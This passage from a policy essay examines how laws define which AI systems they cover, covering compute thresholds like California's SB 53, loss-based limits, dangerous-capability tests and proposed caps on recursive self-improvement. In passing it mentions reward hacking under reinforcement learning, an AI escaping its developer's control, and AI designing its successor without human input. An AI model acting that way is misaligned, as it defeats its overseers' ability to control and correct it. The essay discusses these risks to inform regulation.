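AGI comes closest to being a usable legal term, since a legislature could adopt one of the published tests and appoint somebody to run it. The legislature would then have to decide what share of tasks counts as "most" and whether notes count as memory, and companies would lobby over each decision. The law would still not cover a system that could design a virus but do little else.

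### A threshold that aged badly

Lawmakers can seldom measure what they care about, so they regulate something measurable that they hope correlates with it. Maas calls it "governance misspecification" when the correlation fails and the law still follows the measurable thing. The failure can exist from the start or result from a later change in technology.

In the 1990s, for example, the American government used export controls to try to keep rival countries from obtaining computers powerful enough for military work. Officials could not easily judge what a foreign buyer would do with a machine, so they used its speed as a proxy. The rules covered "high-performance computers", at first defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second.

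The proxy worked only while ordinary computers were much slower than the threshold speed. If computing speed doubles every two years, a type of computer that runs at a quarter of the threshold speed will reach it in four years. The rules then treat what may be an ordinary office computer as a strategic good. The government had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Maas concludes that the controls did less and less to keep computing power from US adversaries, and may have harmed national security by holding back the American computer industry.

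More frequent updates to the threshold would have exempted some of the office computers, but they would not have solved the underlying problem, because the computing power needed for a given military task did not rise as faster machines went on sale. When the government raised the threshold, it let more countries buy enough power for that task, but leaving it unchanged would have restricted almost the whole industry.

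### Ten to the twenty-sixth

Training computation is a useful modern proxy because developers plan it before training starts and record it as they go, and it gives some indication of how capable the finished model will be. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that the best models could now do more with less computation. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many had taken far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an account of the article by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Some of these models had advanced the frontier when they came out.

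SB 53 counts the computation used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations for its original training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore be a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone. Anthropic clarified that Kaplan's figure also includes the later stages, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports. So most of the year's Claude models apparently fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model.

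Anthropic has not said which ones. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below the threshold and that Opus 5 may be too. Nesov expects the larger Mythos and Fable models to be above it. If Nesov is right, SB 53 would still cover Anthropic's most capable models, but not Opus 4.7, which was good enough for researchers to compare with Mythos Preview in the sepsis experiment.

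Anthropic would still be covered by the law, since one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But most of the duties apply to individual models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report any critical safety incident involving one to the state within 15 days. For other foundation models, the law encourages incident reports but does not require them. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under these provisions.

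This gap is likely to widen. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. While the export threshold became too low as computers improved, California's is becoming too high for anyone worried about a particular dangerous ability.

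SB 53's stated aim, however, is to track "the very most advanced" systems, and the yearly review is meant to keep the definition at the frontier. If the best developers spend more on training every year, the review could justify *raising* the threshold, even as models with last year's dangerous abilities became cheap enough for smaller companies to train. The legislature foresaw this and noted that models behind the frontier might one day need a law of their own.

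Anthropic would rather lower the threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. But at Epoch AI's rate, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress, roughly the time since SB 53 became law.

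California cannot change its threshold quickly. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold, which the legislature must then pass. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The European Commission can add individual models, which is slower than applying an automatic threshold but would let it cover an unusually efficient model.

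Other measurements of training have similar weaknesses. One is loss, another way of expressing the perplexity that OpenAI proposed as a common benchmark. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. Kaplan compared loss with a capability score that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's index. IT之家 gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
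|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that blocked any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. This is because reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 much better at solving problems but hardly affected their loss. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers to rely even more on reinforcement learning, and that flaws in this kind of training can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways. SB 53 avoids this problem with loss limits because it counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

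### Triggers based on dangerous abilities

Many AI companies, including Google DeepMind, use a more direct trigger, a model's score on a test for a specific dangerous ability. One ability that companies name in advance is helping people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

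The report describes how an evaluator might test for this. Novices carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the evaluator compares the two groups. If 4 out of 50 succeed without the model and 20 out of 50 with it, the model has raised the success rate from 8 to 40 per cent, and a company that had set its limit at 25 per cent would have to act.

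This procedure doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model is AGI. The result would also be the same if the model had taken only 10²⁴ operations to train. A company can also match the safeguard to the danger. For example, it could restrict answers about viruses but leave the model's other uses alone. If AGI were the trigger, the company would first have to settle a dispute about dozens of unrelated abilities, as OpenAI's directors would have had to do under the old contract with Microsoft.

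SB 53 combines the two approaches. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires each large developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how it will respond to them. Starting with computation makes sense because a developer can calculate it before training a model, but can test the model's capabilities only once it exists. But a model trained with less computation may never be assessed against the capability thresholds, however dangerous it is. Developers also set those thresholds themselves, so a careless company can still comply.

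The tests are also becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A low score can reassure people only while there are tests that current models fail and a dangerous model would pass. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that few such tests were left by early 2026.

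Some thresholds are vague as well. Anthropic's policy includes one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR investigated how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's work, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If a law set the limit at a doubling, a company could cite the low end of that range to argue that it was below the limit, and a regulator could cite the high end to argue that the company had reached it. More measurement could settle this dispute, which is narrower than the one over AGI.

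### The case for looking ahead

Avoiding terms like AGI has a drawback. Maas argues that such terms help governments prepare for systems that do not exist yet, instead of only reacting to the latest release or accident. "Frontier model" describes whatever is most advanced now, and a list of dangerous abilities usually contains those that somebody has already thought to test. A legislature that relies on these alone may write rules that suit existing models but not later ones.

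The record so far gives this argument some support. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the 20 jurisdictions they studied concern what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement generally has to wait for harm. Waiting is tolerable when the harm is a misleading advertisement, but it is a poor plan for an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

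But a law can cover future AI systems without mentioning AGI. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces the description of this as a scenario in which an AI model "can design its own successor without human input". Nobody has built such a system, so the state would be setting the cap in advance. The cap would also apply to a single ability, which would probably appear inside a laboratory well before it transformed the economy.

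A company could easily evade the description if it were taken literally. It could have one employee approve each design its AI produced, then say the process included human input. A limit on resources would be harder to evade. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state would cap the computing power that a company can devote to having AI do AI research. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would also have to disclose how much they use for this. None of this is law yet, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

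If they do, they will have to define AI research, and companies will have reasons to describe their work as something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define what would count towards a similar limit, on computation used to make AI more capable. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress. The safest definition by that standard would count everything an AI company does. They decided against it because computing power that a company moved from capabilities work to safety research would still count towards the limit.
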